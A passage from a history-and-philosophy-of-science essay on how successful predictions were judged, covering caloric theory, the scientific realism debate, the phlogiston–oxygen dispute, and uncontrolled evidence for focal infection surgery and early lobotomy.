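Carnot's theory then produced a prediction as striking as Poisson's bright spot. Water expands when it freezes, so freezing water can push a piston and do work. James Thomson, Lord Kelvin's brother, saw that if water under pressure froze at its usual temperature, an engine could do work without any heat falling from a hotter body to a colder one, which Carnot's theory ruled out. Pressure must therefore lower the freezing point, and in 1849 he calculated the effect as 0.0135 °F for each additional atmosphere. Nobody had observed anything of the kind. Kelvin had a thermometer made that could detect about a hundredth of a degree and reported the test in *The effect of pressure in lowering the freezing-point of water experimentally demonstrated* (1850):

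| Added pressure | Predicted lowering | Observed lowering |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 atmospheres | 0.109 °F | 0.106 °F |
| 16.8 atmospheres | 0.227 °F | 0.232 °F |

Kelvin thought such close agreement must be partly luck, because his measurements were crude. The agreement also made him more confident in Carnot's theory, including the conservation of heat, even though his friend James Prescott Joule had been publishing evidence against that principle for six years.

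The earliest evidence against caloric was half a century old. In 1798 Count Rumford, an American-born physicist who supervised the making of cannon in Munich, bored metal with a blunt tool under water. *Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle* reports that the friction brought 26.5 pounds of cold water to the boil while producing about 270 grams of metal powder. Warming the powder took as much heat as warming the same weight of solid metal, so the powder had not obviously lost any caloric, and the supply of heat seemed inexhaustible. Believers in caloric replied that friction released only a negligible fraction of an enormous store. This was more plausible then than it sounds now, because they already accepted that rubbing a body could release a little electricity without exhausting its supply.

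Joule had stronger evidence than Rumford because he had measurements from several unrelated processes. Between 1843 and 1848 he heated water with an electric current from a dynamo, by forcing it through narrow holes, and by rubbing solids together under water. He also measured the heat from compressing air. Each time he calculated how much work had produced a unit of heat, and the results agreed to within about 15%. There was no plausible reason under the caloric theory for the results to agree. Critics objected that he relied on temperature rises of a few hundredths of a degree. Kelvin objected that nobody had shown the reverse, heat turning into work.

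In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius showed that Carnot and Joule could both be right. An engine turns some heat into work, as Joule's results required, and passes the rest from the hot body to the cold one, as Carnot had thought. Carnot's limit on engines did not depend on the conservation of heat. Kelvin soon agreed. James Thomson's prediction remained correct, and physicists still use the relation behind it.

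### What produced the correct predictions

In 1981, Larry Laudan argued against inferring that a theory is true from its success, and he listed the ether and caloric theories among those that had been successful but false. The philosophers who answered him tried to show that whatever was true in these theories had produced their successes.

John Worrall answered in 1989 that the equations survived. His main example, which he took from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, was Fresnel's formula for how much light glass reflects. For light polarised in one direction, the size of the reflected wave relative to the incoming one is

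sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

where i and r are the angles that the light makes with the perpendicular outside and inside the glass. Fresnel derived this by thinking about vibrations in an ether. The same formula follows from Maxwell's equations, where the quantity that varies is an electric field. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is made of and right about its structure, a view called structural realism. If Wright's history is correct, the equations passed from Fresnel to Maxwell while physicists still believed in an ether, so that step was less of a break than Worrall supposed. But they also survived the ether's removal after 1905.

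The drag that Michelson and Morley considered "fully proved" is an even better example for Worrall. In Einstein's theory, speeds do not simply add. Combining the speed of light in still water, c/n, with the speed v of the water gives

(c/n + v) / (1 + v/(nc)) ≈ c/n + v(1 − 1/n²)

The last term contains Fresnel's fraction exactly, although there is no ether for the water to carry. Fizeau had measured a real effect that supported Fresnel's formula but not his mechanism.

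"Structure" is harder to define in general. Worrall later defined it using Frank Ramsey's technique of replacing every theoretical term with a phrase such as "there is something that". The theory of caloric would then be reduced to the claim that there is something that flows from hot bodies to cold ones, and so on. But the mathematician Max Newman had pointed out in 1928 that if the observable consequences of such a statement are correct and the world contains enough objects, some set of relations among those objects will satisfy it. On this definition, saying that a theory has the right structure adds very little to saying that its predictions came true.

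Stathis Psillos gave a different answer in the 1990s, which he explains in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. A hypothesis deserves credit for a prediction only if the rest of the theory could not have produced the prediction without it and no other reasonable hypothesis available at the time could have replaced it. Parts that fail this test are idle, and Psillos argued that the claim that heat is a material substance was one of them.

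For the speed of sound he seems to be right. Setting dq to zero in Laplace's equation requires only that no heat escapes during a rapid compression. As Mendoza notes, the result follows from any model of heat, though physicists took many years to realise this. Laplace falsely assumed that a gas contains a definite amount of heat, fixed by its pressure and volume. In modern thermodynamics his equation still holds for small changes, but the assumption is false because the heat a gas absorbs between two states depends on how it gets from one to the other. Laplace didn't need the assumption to derive the speed of sound, but his false prediction about specific heats depended on it.

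Timothy Lyons objects to the last part of Psillos's test, because whether another hypothesis was available has no bearing on whether the original one contributed to a prediction. By Lyons's standard, Laplace's false assumption would share the credit for the speed of sound, since he reasoned from it. Peter Vickers and Mario Alai reply that a hypothesis deserves no credit if it contributes to a prediction only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. This works well for Laplace's case, since his assumption implies the equation for small changes. It is less satisfying for Fresnel's drag. Fresnel derived his fraction from a false picture of ether collecting inside transparent bodies, and in 1818 nobody had another way of deriving it. The obvious weaker claim is the formula itself, and crediting only that comes close to Worrall's position, as Vickers recognised.

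Hasok Chang (2003) argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that material caloric was not idle, because beliefs about its properties were central to the theory's successes, and that the survival of part of a theory does not show that the part is true. The first claim fits the theory's other explanations much better than its account of the speed of sound. Caloric theory explained why bodies expand when heated, why gases are springy and why heat spreads out, and each explanation relied on particles of caloric repelling one another.

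Votsis and Schurz reply that the explanation of expansion kept its structure, because more heat produces more outward pressure, and so more volume, whether heat is caloric or the energy of moving molecules. That is true, but the structure is so general that almost any theory of heat would share it. A better reply to Chang is that these explanations were weaker evidence because everyone already knew the facts. *Entropy, Nonequilibrium, Chaos and Infinitesimals* describes how Laplace tried in 1821 to explain gas pressure by repulsion between molecules carrying caloric. His force law alone made the pressure rise with the square of the density, when it should rise in simple proportion, and he corrected this by adding an assumption about how molecules exchange caloric. Chang is right that the calculation depended on the fluid, but Laplace adjusted the theory to reach a result he already knew.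 Cañas (2025) argues in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* that a careful reading of what Black and Lavoisier wrote about the materiality of heat can settle the dispute.

Another critic, Kyle Stanford, suspects that Psillos's method succeeds too easily because philosophers already know which parts of an old theory survive in the current one and tend to credit those parts with the old theory's success. Psillos answers that anyone can examine how a theory produced a prediction without knowing what later replaced it. In practice, physicists at the time managed this only in part. Laplace and Lavoisier refused to commit themselves to the view that heat is a fluid, and the later French mathematicians usually treated the fluid's properties as irrelevant. But they did not notice that they could drop the idea that a body contains a definite amount of heat and still derive the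 speed of sound. Physicists who believed in the ether did worse. Even Michelson and Morley, who refuted one of Fresnel's hypotheses, took a correct numerical prediction as proof of the other.

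## Phlogiston and oxygen when experiments could not separate them

A correct prediction does not favour one theory over another if both make it. Chemists were in this position in the 1780s. Most of them believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier argued that they absorb a substance from the air, which he named oxygen. Historians call the change from phlogiston to oxygen the Chemical Revolution, and they still disagree about how far the evidence justified it.

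### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl took the word "phlogiston" from the Greek for "combustible". In his theory, a substance burns because it contains phlogiston, which escapes in the fire. Most metals turn into a powder called calx when someone heats them in air, and Stahl thought that they were losing phlogiston too:

metal → calx + phlogiston

Charcoal burns almost completely, so chemists took it to be nearly pure phlogiston. This explained why heating a calx with charcoal gives back the metal:

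calx + phlogiston from charcoal → metal

*The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes the experiments that made phlogiston seem real. When tin melts, an ash forms on its surface, and Stahl found that stirring in a little oil, pitch or fat turned the ash back into tin. Sulphuric acid, which does not burn, yielded flammable sulphur when treated with powdered charcoal. Something flammable had apparently moved from the charcoal into the acid.

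Phlogiston theory gave burning, rusting and breathing a common explanation. According to the theory, a flame in a closed vessel goes out because air can hold only so much phlogiston. Stahl thought plants removed phlogiston from the atmosphere, which would otherwise fill up with it.

Chemists who believed in phlogiston made most of the period's discoveries. Henry Cavendish isolated hydrogen in 1766 and called it "inflammable air". Carl Wilhelm Scheele in Sweden and Joseph Priestley in England each isolated oxygen. Priestley named it "dephlogisticated air" because things burned so well in it that he thought it must be able to absorb a lot of phlogiston. Scheele also discovered chlorine. Blumenthal (2013), in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, credits him with predicting and then finding whole families of acids by removing phlogiston from other substances.

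### The weight of a calx

A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, although by Stahl's account the metal has lost phlogiston. Chemists knew of such cases before Stahl. He suggested that a calx is heavier because it is denser, but Robert Boyle had already found that calces are less dense than metals.

In 1764 the French chemist Chardenon proposed that phlogiston is naturally light and makes any body containing it weigh less. A critic replied that everyone who believed in universal gravitation would be against him. In 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general gain weight when heated to form a calx, and suggested that phlogiston buoys metals up because it is lighter than air. But buoyancy depends on volume, so the air should support the bulkier calx more than the metal. In 1778 Pierre-Joseph Macquer, who wrote the leading French textbook and passionately defended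 phlogiston, admitted that none of these explanations was satisfactory.

Lavoisier had meanwhile heated metals in closed vessels and found that they gained about as much weight as the air lost. In the same year, 1774, Priestley heated red lead, a calx of lead, and collected a large volume of air and a little water from it. He concluded that these must account for the extra weight, but he kept phlogiston. Macquer and most later phlogiston chemists came to a similar view, in which a metal loses phlogiston and absorbs something from the air at the same time:

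weight of calx = weight of metal − phlogiston lost + matter absorbed

If a metal absorbs matter that weighs more than the phlogiston it loses, the resulting calx is heavier than the metal. The weight gain therefore refuted only the auxiliary assumption that nothing enters the metal as phlogiston leaves.

This reply was reasonable, but it weakened the case for phlogiston. As Blumenthal and Ladyman point out, Stahl's main evidence had been that some substance passes between a metal and its surroundings. Chemists could now collect and weigh such a substance, and it was not phlogiston. Mercury was especially hard to explain because its calx turns back into metal when heated alone, with no charcoal to supply phlogiston.

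### Cavendish's two opinions

In 1783 Priestley used a lens to heat lead calx in hydrogen. He thought at the time that hydrogen was phlogiston, so he expected the calx to absorb it and become lead. The hydrogen disappeared and lead formed. Lavoisier replied that oxygen had left the calx and combined with the hydrogen to make water, which Priestley had missed because he had done the experiment over water. When Priestley repeated it over mercury, he found the water.

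Lavoisier's reply depended on a discovery by Cavendish, who had exploded hydrogen with oxygen and obtained water. Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of the two gases. Cavendish preferred to treat water as an element and the gases as forms of it:

hydrogen = water + phlogiston

oxygen = water − phlogiston

Cavendish treated hydrogen as water with excess phlogiston and oxygen as water lacking phlogiston. When the gases combine, the excess in one makes up for the lack in the other, leaving only water. He could also restate almost any of Lavoisier's explanations in terms of phlogiston. Where Lavoisier held that a body absorbs oxygen, Cavendish could hold that it loses phlogiston and gains water.

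| Experiment | With oxygen | With Cavendish's phlogiston |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury heated in air becomes a heavier calx | Mercury absorbs oxygen | Mercury loses phlogiston and gains water |
| Hydrogen and oxygen explode and leave water | The gases combine | Phlogiston passes from one gas to the other, and both become water |
| Steam passes over red-hot iron and hydrogen comes out | Iron takes oxygen from the steam | Iron gives phlogiston to some of the water and absorbs some |
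| Lead calx heated in hydrogen becomes lead and leaves water | Oxygen leaves the calx and joins the hydrogen | The calx takes phlogiston from the hydrogen and releases water |

In *Experiments on Air* (1784), Cavendish set out both theories and judged that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest". He explained that perhaps no body is entirely free of water, and that he knew no way to move phlogiston from one body to another without possibly moving water too. He kept phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory. A weaker reason concerned plants, which burn to water and a few gases. If Lavoisier was right, a plant is a simpler substance than these products, but Cavendish thought it more natural for the great variety of plants to come from greater complexity.

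Historians disagree about how good this theory was. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, finds no contradictions in it. Blumenthal and Ladyman find several, mostly in its treatment of acids. In a metal calx, adding phlogiston was equivalent to removing oxygen and adding water. But the theory could explain the gases from nitric acid only if adding phlogiston was equivalent to removing oxygen alone in some reactions and water alone in another. Blumenthal and Ladyman add that if Cavendish had weighed the gases in his later experiments, or combined nitrogen and oxygen without water present, he would have had to give up important parts of the theory. Richard Kirwan, an Irish chemist who also believed in phlogiston, objected that hydrogen keeps all its properties however thoroughly it is dried. Cavendish could have answered that drying does not remove chemically combined water,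 but that would have made his theory even harder to test.

Cavendish was right that the familiar experiments on metals and water could not decide between the phlogiston and oxygen theories, but some parts of his own theory were testable. In 1787 Kirwan told Guyton that Cavendish had renounced phlogiston, though Cavendish never announced this.

### What Lavoisier got wrong

Lavoisier's theory also had serious faults, many of them known to chemists of the time. He chose the name "oxygen", meaning "acid-former", because he believed that all acids contain it. He therefore expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, and he tried repeatedly between 1777 and 1782 to find one, without noticing the water. Cavendish objected in 1784 that nobody could remove the acidity of marine acid, now called hydrochloric acid, by adding phlogiston, which he considered equivalent to removing oxygen. Lavoisier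 trusted that better techniques would extract the oxygen, and he listed the rest of the acid as an element, the "muriatic radical". But the acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine, as Humphry Davy later argued.

Lavoisier's account of fire was also wrong. He thought oxygen gas consists of an oxygen base combined with caloric, his fluid of heat. In his theory, a burning substance takes up the base and releases the caloric, so the heat comes from the gas. Fire should therefore need oxygen gas, and should give off heat because the gas condenses into a liquid or solid. But burning charcoal produces another gas and plenty of heat, and gunpowder burns without air, using oxygen from its solid ingredients. Claude-Louis Berthollet, later one of Lavoisier's closest allies, raised the case of gunpowder, and in Chang's view Lavoisier answered it only with assumptions that led to no new predictions.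 By 1790 chemists also knew that many substances burn in chlorine, which Lavoisier's followers had to regard as a compound of oxygen.

Lavoisier's chemistry also assumed more hypothetical substances than the phlogiston theory did. Klein (2015), in *A Revolution that never happened*, counts 27 in his system and only two, phlogiston and the matter of heat, in the older one. Lavoisier used caloric to explain heat and flames, as earlier chemists had used phlogiston. Caloric was weightless, so his careful weighing could not show that it existed.

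### Whether the evidence favoured oxygen

According to Chang, the philosopher Philip Kitcher conceded in 1993 that neither theory was clearly better at first, but argued that by the mid-1780s Lavoisier could explain far more of the experiments consistently. Kitcher relies largely on Kirwan's failure to save phlogiston. Kirwan identified phlogiston with hydrogen and claimed that it combines with oxygen to make water at high temperatures and "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, at lower ones. This let him explain the weight of calces by the fixed air in them. But chemists could get no fixed air from a calx that was free of carbon, and in 1791 Kirwan gave up because he knew of no clear experiment in which hydrogen and oxygen formed fixed air.

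Chang replies that Kirwan's defeat did not refute Cavendish's version, and that Kitcher passes too quickly over Lavoisier's mistakes. He thinks it is hard to say which theory fitted the facts better without an agreed way to weigh their failures against each other. He also argues that chemists changed sides more slowly and less completely than most histories suggest. His list of 24 dissenters includes some who never gave up phlogiston, others who hesitated or combined the two theories, and younger chemists such as Davy who attacked Lavoisier on new grounds. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised the astronomer William Herschel to avoid the word "caloric" because the French system "already totters on its base".

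The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, notes that three of the chemists on it had died by 1786 and that another, Johan Gadolin, published the first Swedish textbook of Lavoisier's chemistry in 1798. Berthollet is also on it, though he disagreed with Lavoisier mainly about acids. Kusch cites the historian Carleton Perrin's count for France, where 45 authors had accepted the central claims of the new chemistry by 1789, another 24 publicly supported it in the 1790s, and only 6 continued to resist.

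A more detailed comparison also counts against Chang. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, compare the main phlogiston theories with Lavoisier's on topics such as gases, calces, acids and heat, using only what chemists could have known at the time. They conclude that the balance began to turn in 1785 and was overwhelmingly in Lavoisier's favour by 1790–91, even though several of his claims were by then in trouble. These dates fit the conversions fairly well. Antoine-François de Fourcroy, who assisted in Lavoisier's laboratory, recalled that Lavoisier had been alone in his opinion from 1777 to 1785.

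Kusch grants Chang, for the sake of argument, that experiment and theory did not settle the matter, but he maintains that the converts had "overwhelmingly good" indirect reasons, such as Lavoisier's record and standing and the reliability of the people who vouched for his results. His main example comes from Karl Hufbauer's history of German chemistry. In 1790 and 1791 several German supporters of phlogiston claimed that fresh mercury calx gives off no oxygen and that Lavoisier had therefore botched a central experiment. When chemists in Berlin repeatedly found oxygen, their opponents blamed water that the calx had absorbed. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt repeated the experiment before more than a dozen witnesses, partly with calx that his opponents had sent him. The oxygen weighed as much as the calx had lost, and the resistance faded within months.

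This was an excellent test of whether Lavoisier had reported his results correctly, but a poor test of whether phlogiston exists. Cavendish had agreed in 1784 that mercury calx contains oxygen absorbed from the air and gives it off on heating, and his phlogiston theory explained this. German chemists thus settled the dispute with an experiment that both theories could explain. Their trust in Lavoisier as an experimenter was well founded, but it would also have been a reason to accept caloric and Lavoisier's theory of acids. Kusch's indirect reasons are good evidence for measurements but weaker evidence for the theories built on them.

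Klein adds a practical reason. By the 1780s almost every phlogiston chemist had a different version of the theory, which made it hard to teach. Lavoisier offered a single system with names that showed what each compound contained. In 1792 the Prussian academy asked Martin Heinrich Klaproth, Germany's most famous chemist, to assess Lavoisier's textbook. He answered that he could not decide until he had instruments precise enough to repeat the synthesis of water. As far as Klein knows, he never did the experiment, but by 1807 he was teaching the new system. (Kusch, however, counts him among Lavoisier's supporters in the earlier dispute over mercury calx.) Klein calls accepting the system rational, given the goals chemists shared. Ease of teaching seems a fair reason to adopt a common language, but it doesn't show that a theory is true.

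The strongest case for the converts is therefore the direct comparison of the theories around 1790, which favours Lavoisier's account of what substances are made of much more than his account of heat or acids. This comparison does not show that Cavendish judged badly in 1784. He had to choose between phlogiston and Lavoisier's theory as it then stood, because modern chemistry, which rejects much of both, was not available to him. Judging chemists by whether they sided with the winning theory can even treat a mistake as good judgment. Priestley, the most famous defender of phlogiston, moved closer to Lavoisier in 1788 by accepting that oxygen causes acidity, a claim Cavendish had rightly doubted four years earlier.

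## Focal infection surgery and lobotomy judged without control groups

In the first half of the twentieth century, two kinds of surgery for mental illness spread mainly because patients seemed to get better afterwards. In focal infection surgery, surgeons removed teeth, tonsils and sometimes whole organs to get rid of hidden infections. In lobotomy, they cut nerve fibres in the front of the brain. Doctors could have tested both operations by comparing their patients with untreated ones, but very few did. Their situation differed from that of Henry Cavendish, who knew of no experiment that could decide between phlogiston and oxygen.

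### Hidden infections as a cause of disease

From about 1912 the Chicago physician Frank Billings and his colleague Edward Rosenow argued that a small, painless pocket of infection, which they called a focus, could cause disease elsewhere in the body. The focus was usually an abscess at the root of a tooth or an infected tonsil. Billings said that bacteria leave the focus in the blood, lodge in other tissue and multiply there. He gave this explanation at a medical meeting where a Memphis doctor, Fontaine (1920), presented the cases in *A Clinical Study of the End Results of Some Focal Infections*.

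To explain why one patient got arthritis and another heart disease, Rosenow proposed that bacteria acquire an affinity for particular tissues, which he called elective localization. As evidence, he described injecting animals with bacteria from patients in *Elective Localization and Focal Infection from Oral Sepsis* (Rosenow, 1919). Streptococci from one patient's infected tooth, for example, settled in the animals' teeth and dental nerves.

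None of this was far-fetched at the time. Hilton (2024), in *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*, points out that doctors knew fevers could cause delirium, that tetanus and diphtheria bacteria did their damage through toxins, and that bad teeth were associated with infection of the heart. In 1913 researchers found the syphilis microbe in the brains of patients who had died of general paralysis, a common form of insanity, so other forms might be caused by infection too. Bunting (1920), in *Focal Infection*, found that dentists almost unanimously agreed that infections around the teeth were a grave threat to general health, but agreed much less about what to do.

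The weakness was that these infections were so common. Rosenow cited one survey in which 66% of 1,000 patients with chronic diseases had marked infection in the mouth, and another in which 88% of the patients at a Boston hospital had dental abscesses. But he also cited A. D. Black's figures for people examined whether or not they had any complaint. Black found infection around the teeth in 56% of those under 25, 87% of those in their thirties and everyone over 50. The surveys probably defined infection differently, so nobody could compare the percentages directly. Even so, a doctor who looked for a focus in a middle-aged patient was almost certain to find one, whatever the patient's illness.

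A dentist named Howe reported 40,000 abscessed teeth among 50,000 children. He argued that the abscesses could hardly matter much, since these children did not have the crippling arthritis that abscesses supposedly caused in adults. Rosenow replied that Howe had not said how many of the children later developed other illnesses. This was a fair request for more data, but the same request applied to Rosenow's own side, which had no figures for comparable healthy adults.

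### Improvement as proof

Supporters relied mainly on patients who improved after an operation. Fontaine described about 100 cases selected from his practice over two years. He attributed a symptom to a focus only if he could find no other cause, other treatments had failed, and removing the focus brought prompt and lasting relief. He reported that none of the symptoms had returned. The third condition guaranteed this result, because it excluded any patient who relapsed. Fontaine also mentioned about eight patients with chronic arthritis whom he had failed to help, but he did not count them against the theory. A Boston doctor in the audience called the results striking and complained that most papers on the subject did not follow patients for nearly as long.

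Rosenow reported that when patients failed to improve, many physicians took this as presumptive evidence that "the particular operation was not properly performed or that other foci exist". If a patient got worse immediately after surgery, they took that as a sign of a causal connection. Because improvement, no change and deterioration all counted in favour of the theory, doctors could not learn from their results that it was wrong, a problem that psychoanalysis would share.

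Each excuse was medically reasonable. Billings explained that removing a focus stops new bacteria from spreading but does nothing about those already in the joints, so an operation could disappoint even when the diagnosis was correct. Only a comparison with untreated patients could then distinguish a true theory from a false one. Billings knew how to make such a comparison. In the same discussion, he said that he had tested bacterial vaccines on these patients and that the controls "got along just as well" as those who received the injections. He therefore advised against the vaccines.

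Rosenow condemned the needless removal of living teeth, but when there was doubt and the patient was seriously ill, he advised extraction because it "will do no harm", while leaving the teeth in place might. In the same paper, he described a patient with arthritis who developed a high fever the day after having several teeth extracted and died within two weeks.

### Henry Cotton's operations

Henry Cotton took the theory furthest. He had trained in Munich under Emil Kraepelin and Alois Alzheimer, and was a protégé of Adolf Meyer, the most influential American psychiatrist of the time. In 1907 he took charge of the state mental hospital in Trenton, New Jersey, where he began as a reformer, abolishing mechanical restraints and introducing occupational therapy. By 1916 he was convinced that focal infection caused the major mental illnesses, and he was having patients' teeth removed. When patients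 did not recover, he looked for infection elsewhere in the body, and his surgeons took out tonsils, stomachs, spleens, cervixes and colons. Cotton did many of the operations himself, although according to Hektoen International (2023) he had no surgical training.

Cotton reported cure rates as high as 85%. He lectured at Princeton, and the *New York Times* praised him as a scientific genius. Between 30% and 40% of the patients whose colons he removed died. Davidson's *Bayard Holmes (1852–1924) and Henry Cotton (1869–1933)* reports that Cotton admitted to a mortality of 25–30%, which he blamed on the poor physical condition of long-term patients. He sometimes operated without consent or against the family's wishes.

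These doctors' treatment of their own children shows that they accepted the theory. Cotton had his sons' teeth removed as a precaution. Bayard Holmes, a Chicago surgeon, believed that schizophrenia came from a toxin made by bacteria in the bowel. In 1916 he made an opening in the appendix of his son Ralph, who had the disease, so that the colon could be washed out daily. Ralph died four days later. Holmes and his associates later operated on other patients, 22 in all by 1919, and Davidson reports that Holmes left his son's case out of his publications. When a colleague could not reproduce his laboratory findings, Holmes dismissed him.

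### How a useless operation can appear to cure most patients

Unreliable records may partly explain Cotton's 85%, but a surgeon could honestly report a similar figure for an operation that does nothing. Some mental illnesses come in episodes that end on their own, while others last for decades. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients with a good outlook and 100 with a poor one. Without treatment, 80% of the first group and 10% of the second will recover within a year.

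A surgeon operates on 100 of them. He prefers patients who have fallen ill recently and are strong enough for surgery, so he chooses 80 with a good outlook and 20 with a poor one. The operation has no effect. The number who recover is

(80 × 0.8) + (20 × 0.1) = 64 + 2 = 66

Another 34 are still ill. But the surgeon operated when they were at their worst, and most long illnesses fluctuate. If half of these patients are in a better spell when he examines them, he can count those 17 as improved and report that 83% of his patients recovered or improved.

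Comparing them with the patients he did not choose would make matters worse. The table counts only full recoveries:

| Patients | Good outlook | Poor outlook | Recover within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's choice, operated on | 80 | 20 | 66% |
| Those he passed over | 20 | 80 | 24% |
| Every second patient, operated on | 50 | 50 | 45% |
| The other half, left alone | 50 | 50 | 45% |

The operation appears to almost triple the chance of recovery when the surgeon chooses the patients, but has no effect when they are chosen by a fixed rule. A surgeon who keeps choosing patients the same way will only become more confident in the wrong answer, even after operating on 10,000 of them.

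### The New York trial

George Kirby, who ran the New York Psychiatric Institute and was another protégé of Meyer, doubted Cotton's claims. He had two junior colleagues, the psychiatrist Clarence Cheney and the bacteriologist Nicolas Kopeloff, test them. According to Simon Wessely's 2009 commentary for the James Lind Library, they first diagnosed each patient and looked for infections, then assigned alternate patients to surgery. They considered using past patients for comparison but decided against it, because any special attention tends to improve the condition of hospital patients. Both groups therefore lived in the same wards at the same time, under the same doctors.

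Kopeloff and Cheney (1922), in *Studies in Focal Infection*, compared 27 patients whose infected teeth and tonsils had been removed with 33 whose had not. The operated patients did no better. Kopeloff and Kirby (1923), in *Focal Infection and Mental Disease*, covered 120 patients, 58 who had surgery and 62 who did not. According to *Intestinal microbiota, probiotics and mental health*, the surgeons removed all the patients' tonsils and an average of five teeth each. Later they also operated on sinuses and cervixes. Davidson reports that 38% of patients responded with surgery and 47% without it.

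The trial showed that the operations came nowhere near curing 85% of patients, but its groups were too small to rule out a benefit of up to about nine percentage points.

The doctors had also written down a prognosis for each patient before treatment. They had forecast every recovery among the operated patients, and nobody with a poor prognosis recovered. Only one patient improved unexpectedly. Most of those with a good prognosis had what psychiatrists now call bipolar disorder, and most of those with a poor one had schizophrenia. Diagnosis predicted who would get well, and knowing who had surgery did not improve the prediction. This is direct evidence that the apparent cures were natural recoveries, like those in the worked example.

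The trial had two weaknesses. Alternation is easier to manipulate than random allocation, because a doctor who knows which group comes next can delay or hurry a patient to change their group. The New York doctors also removed no colons, because their surgical adviser, who had earlier performed such operations for Cotton, thought none of the patients needed it. A determined supporter could have argued that the worst foci were still in place. But Cotton had attributed many of his cures to removing teeth and tonsils alone, and anyone who wanted to remove colons, an operation that killed 30% of patients, should have produced the comparison themselves.

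### Why the operations continued

Kopeloff presented the results to the American Psychiatric Association in one of its most popular sessions, and a doctor from another asylum said he had reached similar conclusions. Cotton's reputation suffered, but he carried on and later made a successful tour of Britain, where some prominent doctors supported his main idea.

Part of the explanation is that people who could have stopped Cotton protected him. Meyer sent a young psychiatrist, Phyllis Greenacre, to examine the work at Trenton. Her report questioned most of Cotton's data, and Wessely thinks Meyer probably suppressed it. Cotton also survived an investigation by the New Jersey Senate in 1925 and kept his mortality figures out of the newspapers. The state had reasons to leave him alone, since it hoped his cures would reduce the cost of long-term care and his fame attracted fee-paying patients.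 The hospital's board finally removed him as medical director in 1930, partly because he was running a profitable private practice while employed by the state, but it made him director of research. He died in 1933, still defending his theory. LAist's *Madhouse* (2005) reports that the hospital routinely removed patients' teeth until 1960.

Families wanted the operations too. Irving Fisher, an economist at Yale, brought his daughter Margaret to Trenton in 1919 after another asylum could do little for her. Cotton persuaded him that she needed surgery on her cervix. She died of blood poisoning, probably caused by the treatment, but Fisher continued to support Cotton's theory. He was one of the best statistical minds in America, so it seems unlikely that he simply failed to understand evidence. Cotton had offered hope when the other asylum had not. Edward Strecker, a Philadelphia psychiatrist,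 said in the discussion of the New York trial that neuropsychiatrists had received enquiries about the operations every day for the past year, and it was no longer enough for a doctor to say that he did not believe in them.

Critics outside psychiatry objected early. The Philadelphia neurologist Mills (1920), in *The Question of Dental Infection*, knew of twenty or more patients whose teeth had been removed to treat nervous or mental diseases, some with results so harmful that he thought the procedure almost criminal. In December 1921 an editorial in a dental journal, reprinted as *The Swinging Back of the Pendulum* (1922), complained of a decade of "focal-infection hysteria". The journal had received articles that described one to three patients who improved after losing a dead tooth and concluded that dentists should remove every dead tooth. Longer experience had since shown that the improvement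 was often temporary.

The debate over focal infection continued for another thirty years after 1921. Hilton estimates that surgeons removed the tonsils of about 80,000 British children a year in the 1920s, largely as a precaution, and some of the children died. Rocca, Fornaini and colleagues (2020), in *Focal Infection and Periodontitis*, write that the theory was most popular between 1930 and 1950. They consider a 1940 review by Hobart Reimann and Paul Havens the most influential criticism of it. Reimann and Havens concluded that removing infected teeth to cure disease elsewhere in the body was still experimental and hazardous.

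Rocca and colleagues date the end of the theory to a 1952 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The editorial gave three reasons: many patients had not improved after their foci were removed, many people with the same diseases had no focus, and foci were "as common in apparently healthy persons as in those with disease". The last point was already visible in the figures Rosenow published in 1919.

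The focal infection theory was also partly right. Bacteria from the mouth can infect damaged heart valves, and researchers have found associations between gum disease and diabetes, heart disease and several other conditions, though it is still uncertain whether gum disease causes any of them. Doctors in the 1910s took a real mechanism with a few good examples and extended it to almost every disease they could not otherwise explain.

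### Moniz's first twenty patients

Lobotomy had much less science behind it. By 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz was well known for inventing a way to show the brain's blood vessels on X-rays. He believed that thoughts depend on connections between nerve cells, and that in some mentally ill people these connections had become fixed, so the same ideas kept coming back. He thought that cutting the fibres behind the forehead would force the brain to form new, healthier connections. Nobody had observed the abnormal connections, and no instrument of the time could have shown them.

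Animal research provided some support. At a congress in London that August, the Yale physiologists John Fulton and Carlyle Jacobsen described a chimpanzee that had tantrums when she failed at a task, but stayed calm after they removed much of her frontal lobes. The experiment suggested that frontal damage could make an animal less upset, but gave no reason to think it would cure a disease.

Moniz's colleague Pedro Almeida Lima performed the first operation on 12 November 1935. He drilled holes in the skull and injected alcohol to destroy the fibres. The two men soon replaced the alcohol with an instrument whose wire loop cut out small cores of white matter. Moniz called the operation leucotomy. He judged that seven of the first 20 patients had recovered, seven had improved and six were unchanged.

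Moniz presented these results in Paris in March 1936, less than four months after the first operation. He had followed some patients for only a few weeks, and none for long enough to judge illnesses that fluctuate over months and years. Patients with anxiety and depression did best and those with schizophrenia worst. The New York doctors had found the same pattern in 1923 among patients whose operations made no difference. José Sobral Cid, who ran the asylum that had supplied many of Moniz's patients, thought the operation had damaged their personalities. He stopped sending patients and dismissed the theory of fixed connections as mythology.

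### How lobotomy spread

In September 1936 the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts brought the operation to Washington and renamed it lobotomy. By 1942 they had operated on 200 patients. They reported that 63% had improved and 14% were worse, again without a comparison group. In 1946 Freeman began using a quicker method, in which he pushed a spike modelled on an ice pick through the thin bone above the eye. He could do this in minutes without a surgeon or an operating theatre. Watts objected, and their partnership broke up.

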